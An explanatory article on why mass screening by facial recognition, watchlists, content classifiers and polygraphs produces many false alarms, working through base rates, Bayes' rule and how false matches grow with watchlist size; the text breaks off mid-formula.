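# Base rates, watchlist size and false alarms in mass AI screening

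## What mass screening is and how its errors are counted

Mass screening means checking everyone in a population, without prior suspicion of any of them, to find a few people or acts of interest. Police forces, border agencies, banks and internet companies now use software for the first pass, since it can compare millions of faces, names, payments or messages. The software misses some of the people it should find and flags some it should not. The number of innocent people it flags depends on how many people it checks, how rare the targets are, how long the watchlist is (if there is one) and how close a match the operator requires before the system raises an alarm.

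Much of the difficulty comes from screening people "without prior suspicion". *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, in Scientific American, makes a comparison with medical testing. A patient who comes to a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever belongs to a group in which the disease is fairly common, so a positive test is good evidence of the disease. The same result is much weaker evidence for someone picked at random, and almost everyone in mass screening is, in effect, picked at random.

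Police using live facial recognition might park a van with a camera on its roof on a shopping street and put up signs to tell passers-by. According to the British government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, the officers have a watchlist, a specific list of people wanted by the police or the courts. Software finds each face in the video, turns it into numbers that describe its features, and compares them with the numbers for the watchlist images. When a resemblance is close enough, an officer receives an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether they match. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) puts a typical watchlist at several hundred to a few thousand entries.

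Airline passengers are screened against watchlists before they reach the airport. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs a programme called Secure Flight, which collects every passenger's name, date of birth and gender. According to TSA's *Secure Flight basics*, the agency uses these details to keep people on the No Fly List off aircraft and to pick out people on the Selectee lists for a more thorough check. The programme uses no cameras, and an obvious source of error is two travellers with the same name. The targets are very rare. TSA's *Keeping bad people off planes* (2024) reports over 1 billion passengers in the year to June 2024, and 8,437 confirmed matches to terrorist watchlist records in the agency's last fiscal year, which overlaps with that period. That is roughly one match for every 120,000 passengers.

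OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that analyse what ChatGPT users write and how they behave for signs that someone is planning violence or otherwise breaking the company's rules. Some of these systems are classifiers, which are models that score how strongly a text resembles some category, such as a threat. Trained staff then assess the flagged conversation in context. Context matters because people also write about violence as news, history, fiction or politics, and because a message that looks harmless by itself can be part of a worrying pattern over a long conversation.

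### List search and trait detection

The van and Secure Flight both carry out a list search, in which software checks whether a person is one of N listed people. The ChatGPT classifier carries out trait detection, in which software checks whether a conversation looks like a threat, without being given a name or face to find. A bank also uses trait detection when it checks whether a payment looks like fraud.

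Only a list search has a watchlist size, N, because it compares each person with every entry on a list. When someone walks past a camera linked to a watchlist of 10,000 images, the system makes 10,000 comparisons, and any of them can be wrong. The false match rate (FMR) is the chance that one comparison between two different people scores above the alert threshold, T. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that a person who is not on the watchlist matches at least one entry on it. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, writes this rate as FPIR(N, T) because it depends on both the watchlist size and the threshold. The section on watchlist size derives the formula that links FMR, N and FPIR.

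N is strictly the number of images, which can exceed the number of people. The laboratory's test list held about 180,000 custody photographs of about 116,000 people, because some had several custody records. Including several pictures of one person makes that person easier to find but also adds comparisons for everyone else.

A trait detector makes one judgement per case rather than comparing the case with each entry on a list, so its false positives depend on the detector, the threshold and the kind of people or messages it screens. The nearest thing to a list length is the number of characteristics that a search for unusual behaviour considers together. A committee advising the US government on counterterrorism pointed out in the National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008) that the more characteristics are considered, the more likely an ordinary person's combination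 of them is to look odd. Ordinary people travel to new places, make unusually large withdrawals and telephone strangers. This helps explain why such searches flag so many innocent people, but it does not give a number that works the way N does.

The two kinds of search also differ in what makes an alert correct. In a list search, an alert is correct if the person scanned is the person in the listed photograph. A correct match doesn't prove that the person is guilty or deserves to be on the list. In trait detection, somebody first has to decide what counts as a threat or a fraud, and then find enough examples of it for the software to learn from. The National Research Council committee thought this quite feasible for airport baggage, because many travellers pack forbidden items and opening a bag shows whether it contains one. It expected serious trouble with terrorism, because there are so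 few known cases.

Not everyone accepts this kind of division. In the counterterrorism debate of the 2000s, people made a related distinction between "subject-based" analysis, which starts from a known suspect and follows that person's contacts, money and travel, and "pattern-based" analysis, which searches for combinations of behaviour that might point to terrorism. Taipale (2007), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, called the split a "generally false dichotomy". The objection has some force for whole programmes, which can combine both methods. The European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* describes how national units in the European Union compare airline booking records with law enforcement databases and also process them against pre-determined criteria. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers alongside blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching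 compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, so it is a list search, though for files rather than people.

The distinction still holds for counting errors, however, because it applies to each check and not to the organisation that runs it. A European air passenger can set off an alert because their name resembles a database entry or because their itinerary fits a criterion. Adding names to the database makes only the name alert more likely.

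### One million people in one table

Suppose a system screens a population of 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are targets. The base rate, the share of people screened who are targets, is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The system gives each person a score for how closely they resemble someone on the list or how strongly their behaviour resembles the trait. The operator picks a threshold, and a score above it produces an alert.

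Suppose further that the system flags 80% of the targets and 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, but the College of Policing, which writes professional guidance for police in England and Wales, does advise in *Key performance metrics* (2022) that live facial recognition should wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of people in most scenarios.

| | Targets | Non-targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
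| Alert | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| No alert | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

(A rate of 0.1% gives 999.9 wrong alerts, which the table rounds to 1,000.)

Recall is the share of targets whom the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are misses, or false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets whom the system flags, here 1,000 of 999,900, or 0.1%. For a list search, it is the same as the FPIR. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 1,080, or about 7%. The false share of alerts is one minus precision, or about 93%.

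Recall and the false positive rate each use a single column of the table, so doubling the number of targets can leave both rates unchanged. Precision uses the top row, which includes both targets and non-targets, so it changes with the base rate even when the software stays the same. The next section works through Bayes' rule, which gives the exact relation.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 99.9% accurate. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and the 80 correct alerts plus the 998,900 innocent people left alone make 998,980 correct decisions out of 1,000,000. A critic could also truthfully say that 93% of the system's alerts are wrong, since that figure is a share of the alerts rather than of everyone screened. The useful figure for a shopper about to walk past the van is the 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alert, while an officer who has just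 received an alert needs to know the 7% chance that it is correct.

Accuracy is the least informative of these figures. A broken system that never raised an alert would be right about 999,900 people and score 99.99%, higher than the working system. Google gives the same warning in its teaching material for developers, where a useless model that always answers "no" scores 99% because the target appears only 1% of the time.

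The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls recall the "true recognition rate" and the false positive rate the "false alert rate". The term "false alert rate" can be misread as the share of alerts that are false. In the table, the false alert rate is 0.1%, but 93% of alerts are false. To calculate this rate, the College divides false alerts by everyone who passes the camera, whereas the National Physical Laboratory divides by people who are not on the watchlist. The two results are practically identical when targets are as rare as one in 10,000.

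A published error rate is hard to use without its unit, because the choice of unit can greatly change what the rate means. The laboratory counts "recognition opportunities", so a commuter who passes the van in the morning and again in the evening counts twice. TSA's billion passengers are journeys, so frequent flyers are counted many times. OpenAI writes of flagging "an account or conversation". A false positive rate of 0.1% per message would be far worse for users than 0.1% per account, because one person may send hundreds of messages in a month.

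All the numbers in the table's two middle rows apply to a single threshold setting. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer wrong alerts and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The National Research Council committee observed that most data-mining methods only rank cases from least to most interesting, and people then choose the cutoff, presumably based on how many cases their staff can examine. The College of Policing warns forces against focusing too much on recall, since the accompanying false alerts may become unmanageable.

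### From scan to consequence

A woman who is not on any watchlist walks past the van. A senior officer has already authorised the deployment, and the force has chosen its watchlist. When she enters the zone of recognition, where the camera can get a good enough picture, the software compares her face with the list. Her highest score is nearly always below the threshold, and the system blurs her face and deletes her biometric data at once. Occasionally it is above the threshold, and she becomes one of the 1,000. The next two sections explain how the number of people like her grows when targets are rare and lists are long, and the field trials that follow supply measured rates.

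When the system raises an alert, an officer sees two pictures side by side. The College of Policing calls the officer's assessment adjudication and distinguishes two outcomes when the match is wrong. If the officer sees that the pictures show different people, the College counts a false alert. If officers stop the person and only then discover the mistake, it counts a confirmed false alert. Both go into the false alert rate, although a person whose alert was dismissed on sight will never know about it. British Transport Police forbids action on an alert alone, and the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* tells the public that an alert is not, by itself, grounds for arrest.

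This arrangement is a form of staged screening, in which everyone takes a simple first test and those it flags take a more demanding one. The number of wrong alerts is therefore not enough to measure harm. A better measure is the false positive burden, which is the number of wrong alerts multiplied by the harm each does to the people flagged and the work it creates for the people who check. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American notes, and people tolerate them because each one causes little trouble and a real one saves lives. Similarly, a thousand alerts that an operator dismisses in seconds are a nuisance to the police, but a thousand street stops are a more serious burden. The section on review and follow-up covers the burdens of such stops.

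An air passenger who matches a watchlist may be searched more closely or refused boarding. TSA lets passengers add a redress number to their booking, which is meant to prevent repeated misidentification. At OpenAI, a reviewer may dismiss an alert, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. For a violation, the company can close the account, and the user can appeal. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Even if the alert is dismissed, the user loses some privacy because a stranger has read the conversation.

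The 20 missed targets walk past the van without triggering an alert, so they go through none of these stages and don't appear in the alert records. To measure recall, police therefore have to put volunteers on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many the system catches. This method has its own section because the numbers are often so small.

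## Why rare targets make most alerts false

In mass screening, nearly everyone is a non-target who could trigger a wrong alert, while only the few targets can trigger a correct one. The base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f determine the ratio of correct to wrong alerts.

Suppose a system screens n people. Then nb of them are targets, and the system flags nbr of those. The other n(1 − b) people are not targets, and the system flags n(1 − b)f of them. Dividing the correct alerts by the wrong ones cancels n and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

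odds that an alert is correct = [b / (1 − b)] × [r / f]

The odds are the number of correct alerts for each wrong one. The first bracket is the base-rate odds, the odds that a person is a target before the system screens them. The second bracket, called the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which the system flags targets divided by the rate at which it flags everyone else. In the earlier example of one million people, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.001, or 800. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1 to 12.5, which is the 7% precision in the table, so a person the system flags is still probably not a target.

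### The break-even rule

Wrong alerts outnumber correct ones when the odds fall below 1, which happens when f is greater than rb / (1 − b). When targets are rare, 1 − b is close enough to 1 to ignore, so most alerts are wrong once the false positive rate exceeds recall times base rate.

With a recall of 80% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, most alerts are false if the system wrongly flags more than 0.008% of non-targets, or one in 12,500. The system in the example wrongly flags one in 1,000, which is 12.5 times that limit. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, the rate must be one-ninth of the limit, or about one in 112,500. Better recall helps very little, since raising it from 80% to 100% would improve the odds that an alert is correct by only a quarter.

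The next table keeps the same software and the same million people, and changes only the number of targets.

| Base rate | Targets | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

(The 0.8 is an average: the system would catch the single target four times in five.)

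The number of wrong alerts rises by only ten from the top row to the bottom, because non-targets make up at least 99% of the population throughout. Precision collapses because almost no correct alerts remain. A vendor who tests a product on a sample in which one person in 100 is a target could honestly report a precision of 89%, but a customer who then uses it to search for one person in a million would find that only about one alert in 1,250 is correct.

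### How the warning developed

Psychologists knew of the problem long before computers screened whole populations. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen observed in 1955 that their colleagues confused the chance that a patient with a given diagnosis shows a certain sign with the chance that a patient with the sign has the diagnosis. The first corresponds to recall and the second to precision.

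*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the point to software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate but with a recall of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

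In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch a useful share of break-ins. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares that requirement with published test results. Detectors that flagged unusual behaviour had false positive rates at least ten times too high. But a few others came close, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, although it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests. Axelsson concluded that proving such systems could not succeed would take as much further work as proving that they could.

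The best-known worked example concerns lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined their use in screening staff at US Department of Energy laboratories and similar sites. It used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person. The committee thought polygraphs could not reach 0.90 in practice. It calculated the results at two thresholds.

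| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Innocent share of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 99.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 95% |

The counts agree with Bayes' rule. At the sensitive threshold the false positive rate is 16%, so the likelihood ratio is only 5, and base-rate odds of 1 to 999 become odds of about 1 to 200 that a flagged employee is a spy. At the strict threshold the likelihood ratio is about 51, which raises the odds to about 1 to 20. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The committee judged the choice between these outcomes unacceptable and concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees.

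The same test produces a much smaller share of false alarms in a criminal investigation. In a chapter on the uses of polygraphs, the National Research Council committee compared the employees with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The committee concluded that the base rate matters far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test. That was a fair conclusion for the range of tests it considered, but under Bayes' rule a large enough improvement in accuracy can offset a lower base rate. If targets become a thousand times rarer, a detector with the same recall and a false positive rate a thousand times lower will make up for it, though no polygraph comes near that improvement.

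By then the argument had become part of a political fight. In 2002 the US Defense Department began Total Information Awareness, a research programme to search very large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Congress ended its funding in 2003, but other government data-mining projects continued. Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, of the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, argued against these projects with a medical analogy in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They imagined a disease that affects one American in 1,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Testing all 300 million Americans would find 297,000 of the sick and send nearly 3 million healthy people for an unnecessary biopsy.

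The security expert Bruce Schneier had produced much larger numbers earlier that year in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (Schneier, 2006). He assumed a trillion events a year, such as emails, phone calls and purchases, with ten real plots among them. A false positive rate of 1% would generate a billion false alarms for every plot, or 27 million a day in total. Lowering the rate to one in a million would still leave about 2,750 a day. The arithmetic is correct, but these are alarms about events, and one person can cause many of them. Fewer people would be under suspicion, though Schneier's figures don't show how many.

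### Does it follow that mass screening is useless?

Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are wrong, but it does not by itself show that screening is useless. That conclusion also requires assuming that the false positive rate cannot improve, that nobody can narrow the population, that there is no cheap second test, and that a wrong alert does as much harm as a correct one does good. Many writers still draw the stronger conclusion from the arithmetic. Scientific American states that any data mining meant to catch would-be terrorists "will fail", and gives the same explanation for why "we don't conduct mass screenings for rare diseases".

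The table below starts from the example with 100 targets in a million people and drops these assumptions one at a time. The figures are illustrative.

| Change to the example | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| False positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, same recall | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Operator screens only 10,000 people, who include half the targets | 40 | 10 | 80% |
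| Second test confirms 90% of flagged targets and clears 99% of flagged non-targets | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Finding a target is worth 100 times the harm of a wrong alert | 80 | 1,000 | 7%, but worth following up |

#### A fixed false positive rate

Writers who make the argument usually choose a false positive rate and present it as generous. Jonas and Harper chose 1%, and so did Schneier in the main calculation. The US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, told Congress that even 0.1% would be unachievable. The committee estimated that up to 3 million citizens a year would be wrongly identified. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, found that this estimate could be up to ten times too high, because the committee had assumed that monthly checks would flag mostly different innocent people each time, whereas the same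 people would tend to be flagged repeatedly.

No single rate applies to every task. In some recent police figures for live facial recognition, discussed in a later section, most alerts are correct.

Defenders of the objection answer that no system can lower its false positive rate without missing more targets. Schneier wrote that reducing false alarms "will inevitably raise your false negatives". heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, a German article against scanning faces and private messages, makes the stronger claim that the overall error rate stays the same, so fewer errors of one kind must mean more of the other.

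The first claim is true if an operator keeps the same detector and only moves the threshold. The stronger claim is false even then. In the polygraph example, the sensitive threshold produces 1,600 errors (1,598 innocent people who fail and two spies who pass), while the strict one produces 47. The National Research Council committee pointed out that a better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once. According to an appendix from the National Academies, among tests that catch half the spies, one with an accuracy index of 0.80 produces about three times as many false positives per spy caught as one with an index of 0.90.

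Schneier accepted in the same essay that a well-defined profile of the target would reduce both errors. The dispute is mostly about which targets have such a profile. A wanted person's face is fairly well defined. Jonas and Harper argued that terrorist plots are not, because they are very rare and each is different, whereas banks can learn from thousands of known frauds every year.

Taipale, who answered Jonas and Harper directly in the 2007 Senate testimony, proposed looking for more common activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, and combining the results. This would give the software more examples to learn from. But most identity thieves are not planning an attack, so even a very good detector of identity theft could be bad at finding terrorists.

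Most of the evidence would have to come from combining clues. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002), in *Can Total Information Awareness work*, had similarly suggested that with enough history and repetition, suspicious patterns stand out from the noise. Bayes' rule supports this up to a point. Each independent clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so two clues with a ratio of 20 each multiply the odds by 400 together. Clues that tend to occur together add less. Someone who moves to a new country may well open a bank account, send money abroad and make many international calls, all for the same innocent reason.

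#### A population that cannot be narrowed

Narrowing the population raises the base rate, and the two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. Jonas and Harper allowed an exception where investigators can first reduce the data to a set with a high incidence of real terrorist information. They also favoured following the known contacts of known suspects. Reason (2009), a libertarian magazine, noted that the National Research Council's later report on counterterrorism likewise objected to scanning the general population but not to data mining aimed at particular suspects. Taipale wanted systems to begin with a "risk-adjusted" group, in which targets are more common than in the general population, and called the increase "lift".

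A list can have enormous lift and still be almost entirely wrong. Jonas and Harper describe how Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched records after the attacks of September 11, 2001 for people who might have ties to terrorism. His final list had 1,200 names, including five of the hijackers, and Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of it was wrong. However, the base rate was about one in 16 million (19 hijackers among 300 million people), and one name in 240 on the list was a hijacker, so the list raised the concentration of hijackers more than 60,000-fold. The list is still weak evidence for prediction, because Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, and ethnicity and religion were key elements of his search.

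Crude profiles raise the base rate much less. In a 2012 essay against profiling Muslims at airports, Schneier estimated that the profile would cover about 2.4% of passengers. Even if every attacker belonged to that group, selecting it could raise the base rate only about 42-fold, and Schneier put the chance that a selected passenger was a terrorist at one in 80 million. Attackers outside the group would get less attention, and terrorist organisations could recruit people who don't fit the profile.

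In the table above, narrowing also leaves half the targets unscreened because they are outside the smaller group. An operator who has good reason to pick out 10,000 people already has some grounds for suspicion, so success with that group would not justify screening the other 990,000.

#### No cheap second test

The 3 million biopsies in Jonas and Harper's example are alarming because a biopsy is the only way to confirm the result. If a harmless blood test could first clear 99% of the healthy people, about 30,000 would need a biopsy. The National Research Council committee observed in 2003 that doctors occasionally screen for rare conditions, but that they use either a much more accurate test than the polygraph or a better follow-up test, and that the polygraph has no such follow-up.

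Health services screen whole populations for rare diseases when they test newborns. The Economist (2026) reports that they screen around 40 million babies a year and that about 40,000 have problems. That is one in 1,000, the same base rate as in the imaginary disease and polygraph examples.

Taipale accepted that a single 99.9% accurate test for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people would flag about 100 innocent people for each terrorist, but thought it was a mistake to assume that a real system would stop after one test and treat everyone it flagged as guilty. Jensen and colleagues simulated a system that ranked people by suspicion, used the links between them and made several passes through the data, and they reported much better accuracy. The simulation was deliberately simple, and a DARPA programme related to Total Information Awareness partly funded the researchers' work. The simulation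 shows that several stages could help under the right conditions, but not that those conditions hold for terrorism. The section on review and follow-up covers what second tests achieve in practice.

#### Equal costs for errors

A system can be far better than random selection even if most of its alerts are wrong. Calling it useless for that reason treats 50% precision as the pass mark. Schneier published with approval a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Rudmin supposed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Only 1.3% of alerts would be correct, which Rudmin compared unfavourably with a coin toss. However, only about one in 300,000 suspects chosen by coin toss would be a terrorist. The imagined system is about 4,000 times better than that, as a reader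 commented under Schneier's *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2012).

A more useful standard depends on what the alert leads to. Following up alerts is worthwhile when the odds that an alert is correct are greater than c / v, where v is the value of finding a target and c is the loss from a wrong alert. In the original example, the odds are 1 to 12.5, so the value of finding one target has to be more than 12.5 times the loss from a wrong alert. A bank that phones a customer about a strange payment can easily meet that standard. Schneier gave card fraud as a case where data mining works, partly because a false alarm leads only to a phone call.

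The rule limits false alarms even when the danger is great. No police force could investigate 27 million alarms a day, however valuable it would be to foil a plot. Screening can also do harm beyond the time spent on each alert. The National Research Council committee warned that polygraph screening could damage morale, drive away valuable staff and give managers a false sense of security, although it thought that even a test that caught few spies might deter some people from spying.

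Low precision can also make correct alerts less useful. Axelsson cited research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. An officer who has dismissed a hundred false alerts may dismiss a real one too, and the share of targets stopped would then be lower than the system's measured recall.

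## How false matches grow with the size of the watchlist

Each picture added to a watchlist gives the software one more chance to match each passer-by to the wrong person. The usual formula for this effect appears in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition software.

If a single comparison between two different people goes wrong at the false match rate (FMR), it stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. A passer-by who is not on the list avoids a false alert only if all N comparisons stay below. If the comparisons are independent of each other, the chance of that is (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore:

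FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, this is almost the same as

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

so a list twice as long produces about twice as many false alerts. The short formula can be too high but never too low, because the chance that at least one of N things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. It overshoots when N × FMR is large. It also overshoots when false matches cluster: a passer-by with a common sort of face may match five entries at once, but that is still only one person flagged.

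Suppose a camera scans 30,000 people a day who are not on the list, and the FMR is one in a billion.

| Pictures on the list | FPIR | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 (about one a month) |
| 18,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 0.54 (about one every two days) |
| 180,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 5.4 |

A false match rate of one in a billion comparisons is a strict setting. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of British police software, as Computer Weekly reported, found one false match per 6,000 people with a list of 10,000 faces, or about one per 60 million comparisons. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that such small rates matter because a search has to correctly reject every wrong person on the list, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the list.

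### Longer lists also find more people

The formula counts only mistakes. A longer list also contains more people who may really walk past the camera, and they produce correct alerts.

Suppose each person on the list of 1,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of walking past on a given day, and the system catches 80% of those who do. The operator then adds 17,000 people. The table compares two kinds of addition, assuming the same crowd and FMR as before and one picture per person.

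| List | Correct alerts a day | Wrong alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 0.40 | 0.03 | 93% |
| 18,000 people, the new ones just as likely to appear | 7.2 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 18,000 people, the new ones a hundredth as likely to appear | 0.47 | 0.54 | 46% |

In the second row, precision stays the same because the longer list increases correct and wrong alerts by the same factor. A long list alone is therefore not evidence that most alerts are wrong. However, the number of innocent people flagged still rises 18-fold, and so does the work of checking them.

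In the third row precision falls by half, to 46%, and it is much lower for the new entries alone. They add about 0.07 correct alerts a day and 0.51 wrong ones, so only about 12% of the alerts they cause are correct. The overall figure is higher because it includes alerts for the original 1,000 people, which are more often correct.

Adding a person to the watchlist produces more correct alerts than wrong ones only if their chance of appearing, multiplied by recall, is greater than the number of people scanned multiplied by the FMR. In this example, the person needs at least a 1 in 27,000 chance of walking past that day. Someone who lives in the town probably has that chance, but someone last seen 300 miles away probably doesn't. An operator might still want to include a very dangerous person whose chance is lower, because following up an alert can be worthwhile even when it is probably wrong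 (see the previous section).

### What a higher threshold costs

An operator whose watchlist grows tenfold can keep the FPIR the same by cutting the FMR to a tenth of its previous value. With the same software, this requires raising the threshold.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, and the size of both effects depends on two sets of scores. If someone compares many pairs of photographs and plots the scores, the pairs that show the same person form a hump at the high end of the scale, and the pairs that show different people form a hump at the low end. The two humps overlap a little. Different-person pairs that score above the threshold are false matches, and same-person pairs that score below it are misses.

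When a system compares a passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, only the highest score against a different person matters. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, plotted these highest scores and found that they cluster higher on the scale than different-person scores from single pairs. A longer list raises them further because it is more likely to include a strong look-alike. Same-person scores hardly change, so there is less room for a threshold that separates the two groups.

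People may also find it harder to reject look-alikes drawn from a longer list. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, had volunteers memorise a face and then try to pick it out of six photographs. In some line-ups, the person was replaced by the software's best wrong match from a list of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. With longer lists, volunteers made more wrong identifications and were more confident when they did. The other five photographs were deliberately weaker look-alikes, which helped the wrong person stand out. An officer comparing two pictures side by side also has an easier task than a witness working from memory. Still, the result suggests that a human check may remove a smaller share of the errors as a list grows.

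The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports measurements of the trade-off. The laboratory tested the software that British police use to search for a suspect's face in the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs and other records. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were on a test list of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

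| Threshold | Recall | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts false matches more than tenfold, enough to offset a list about ten times as long, and costs only 1.6 percentage points of recall. The next step, to 0.90, removes the few false matches that remain and costs another 5.5 points. (A threshold of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of a match. Each developer chooses its own scale, so the numbers for one product say nothing about another.)

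Most of the test photographs were sharp and well posed. In less favourable conditions, a high threshold causes the software to miss many more true matches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that even with good portraits, in at least 5% of images the software often ranked the right person first but gave a score no higher than a false match might get. A detective looking through a ranked list of candidates could still find that person, but a street camera that raises an alert only above a high threshold would miss them.

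Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how badly a fixed threshold can fail when image quality drops. They used custody photographs of about 13,000 Black men and set the threshold at 0.495 using clear images. At that threshold, the software recognised 99.8% of the men who were on the list and correctly rejected 99.8% of those who were not. The researchers then shrank the search images to 14 by 14 pixels, enlarged them again and kept the same threshold. The software then recognised only about 1% of the men on the list. It also made practically no false matches, because almost nothing scored above the threshold.

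Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the loss. The best threshold for these degraded images was about 0.32, at which the software recognised 64% of the listed men and wrongly matched 35% of the others. The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across 36 combinations of list and image quality, and an operator cannot know in advance how clear the next face will be.

Lengthening the list from 2,500 to 12,500 men moved the best threshold by only about 0.02, while degrading the images moved it by about 0.17. This is some evidence that operators should worry about image quality before list size. But these lists were short, and Pangelinan and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for lists of millions.

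One proposed method uses no threshold. Ten separately trained versions of the software search the watchlist, and the system reports a match only if all ten rank the same person first. When it reported a match for someone who was on the list, it named the right person 97% to 100% of the time, even with badly degraded images. However, with clear images it wrongly matched about 6% of the men who were not on the list. At that rate, a crowd of 30,000 would produce about 1,800 false alerts a day. In its present form, the method could help a detective with a single photograph, but it is unsuitable for mass screening.

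The best commercial software does very well on good photographs. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), algorithms from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of listed people in NIST's tests at an FPIR of 0.1%. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest round, including searches of a list of 12 million people. An FPIR of 0.1% would still produce 30 false alerts a day among 30,000 passers-by. If the software followed the formula, an FPIR that low on a list of 12 million would require an FMR of about one in 12 billion.

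### Software that does not follow the formula

Most algorithms make N separate comparisons and sort the results, but NIST warns that the formula does not apply to "a significant minority" that work differently. For some of these, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) stays roughly constant as the list grows.

NIST describes two ways in which algorithms depart from the simple method. Some adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search, so a passer-by who resembles many entries fairly well may get lower adjusted scores than someone who strongly resembles just one. Others arrange the list in advance as a network of similar faces and follow its links towards the closest ones, so they never make all N comparisons.

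With a flat FPIR, an operator could add names without adding many false alerts, and precision would rise if any of the new people appeared. But a longer list contains closer look-alikes, so software that keeps the FPIR constant presumably has to apply a stricter standard to every match and will miss some real ones. Scores also become harder to interpret, because the score for the same two photographs can change when the operator adds a third person to the list.

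A buyer therefore cannot work out the FPIR from a test of single comparisons without knowing how the software searches. NIST recommends testing list searches separately. The safest test would use a list as long as the operator's planned watchlist.

### Who is on the list, and who gets scanned

The formula also assumes that any two different people are equally likely to produce a false match. In practice, software confuses people of the same sex, similar age and similar ethnic background more easily. NIST therefore replaces the single FMR with a matrix, a table that has a separate rate for each pair of groups. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of list entries from each group, the rate for a passer-by from group i is approximately

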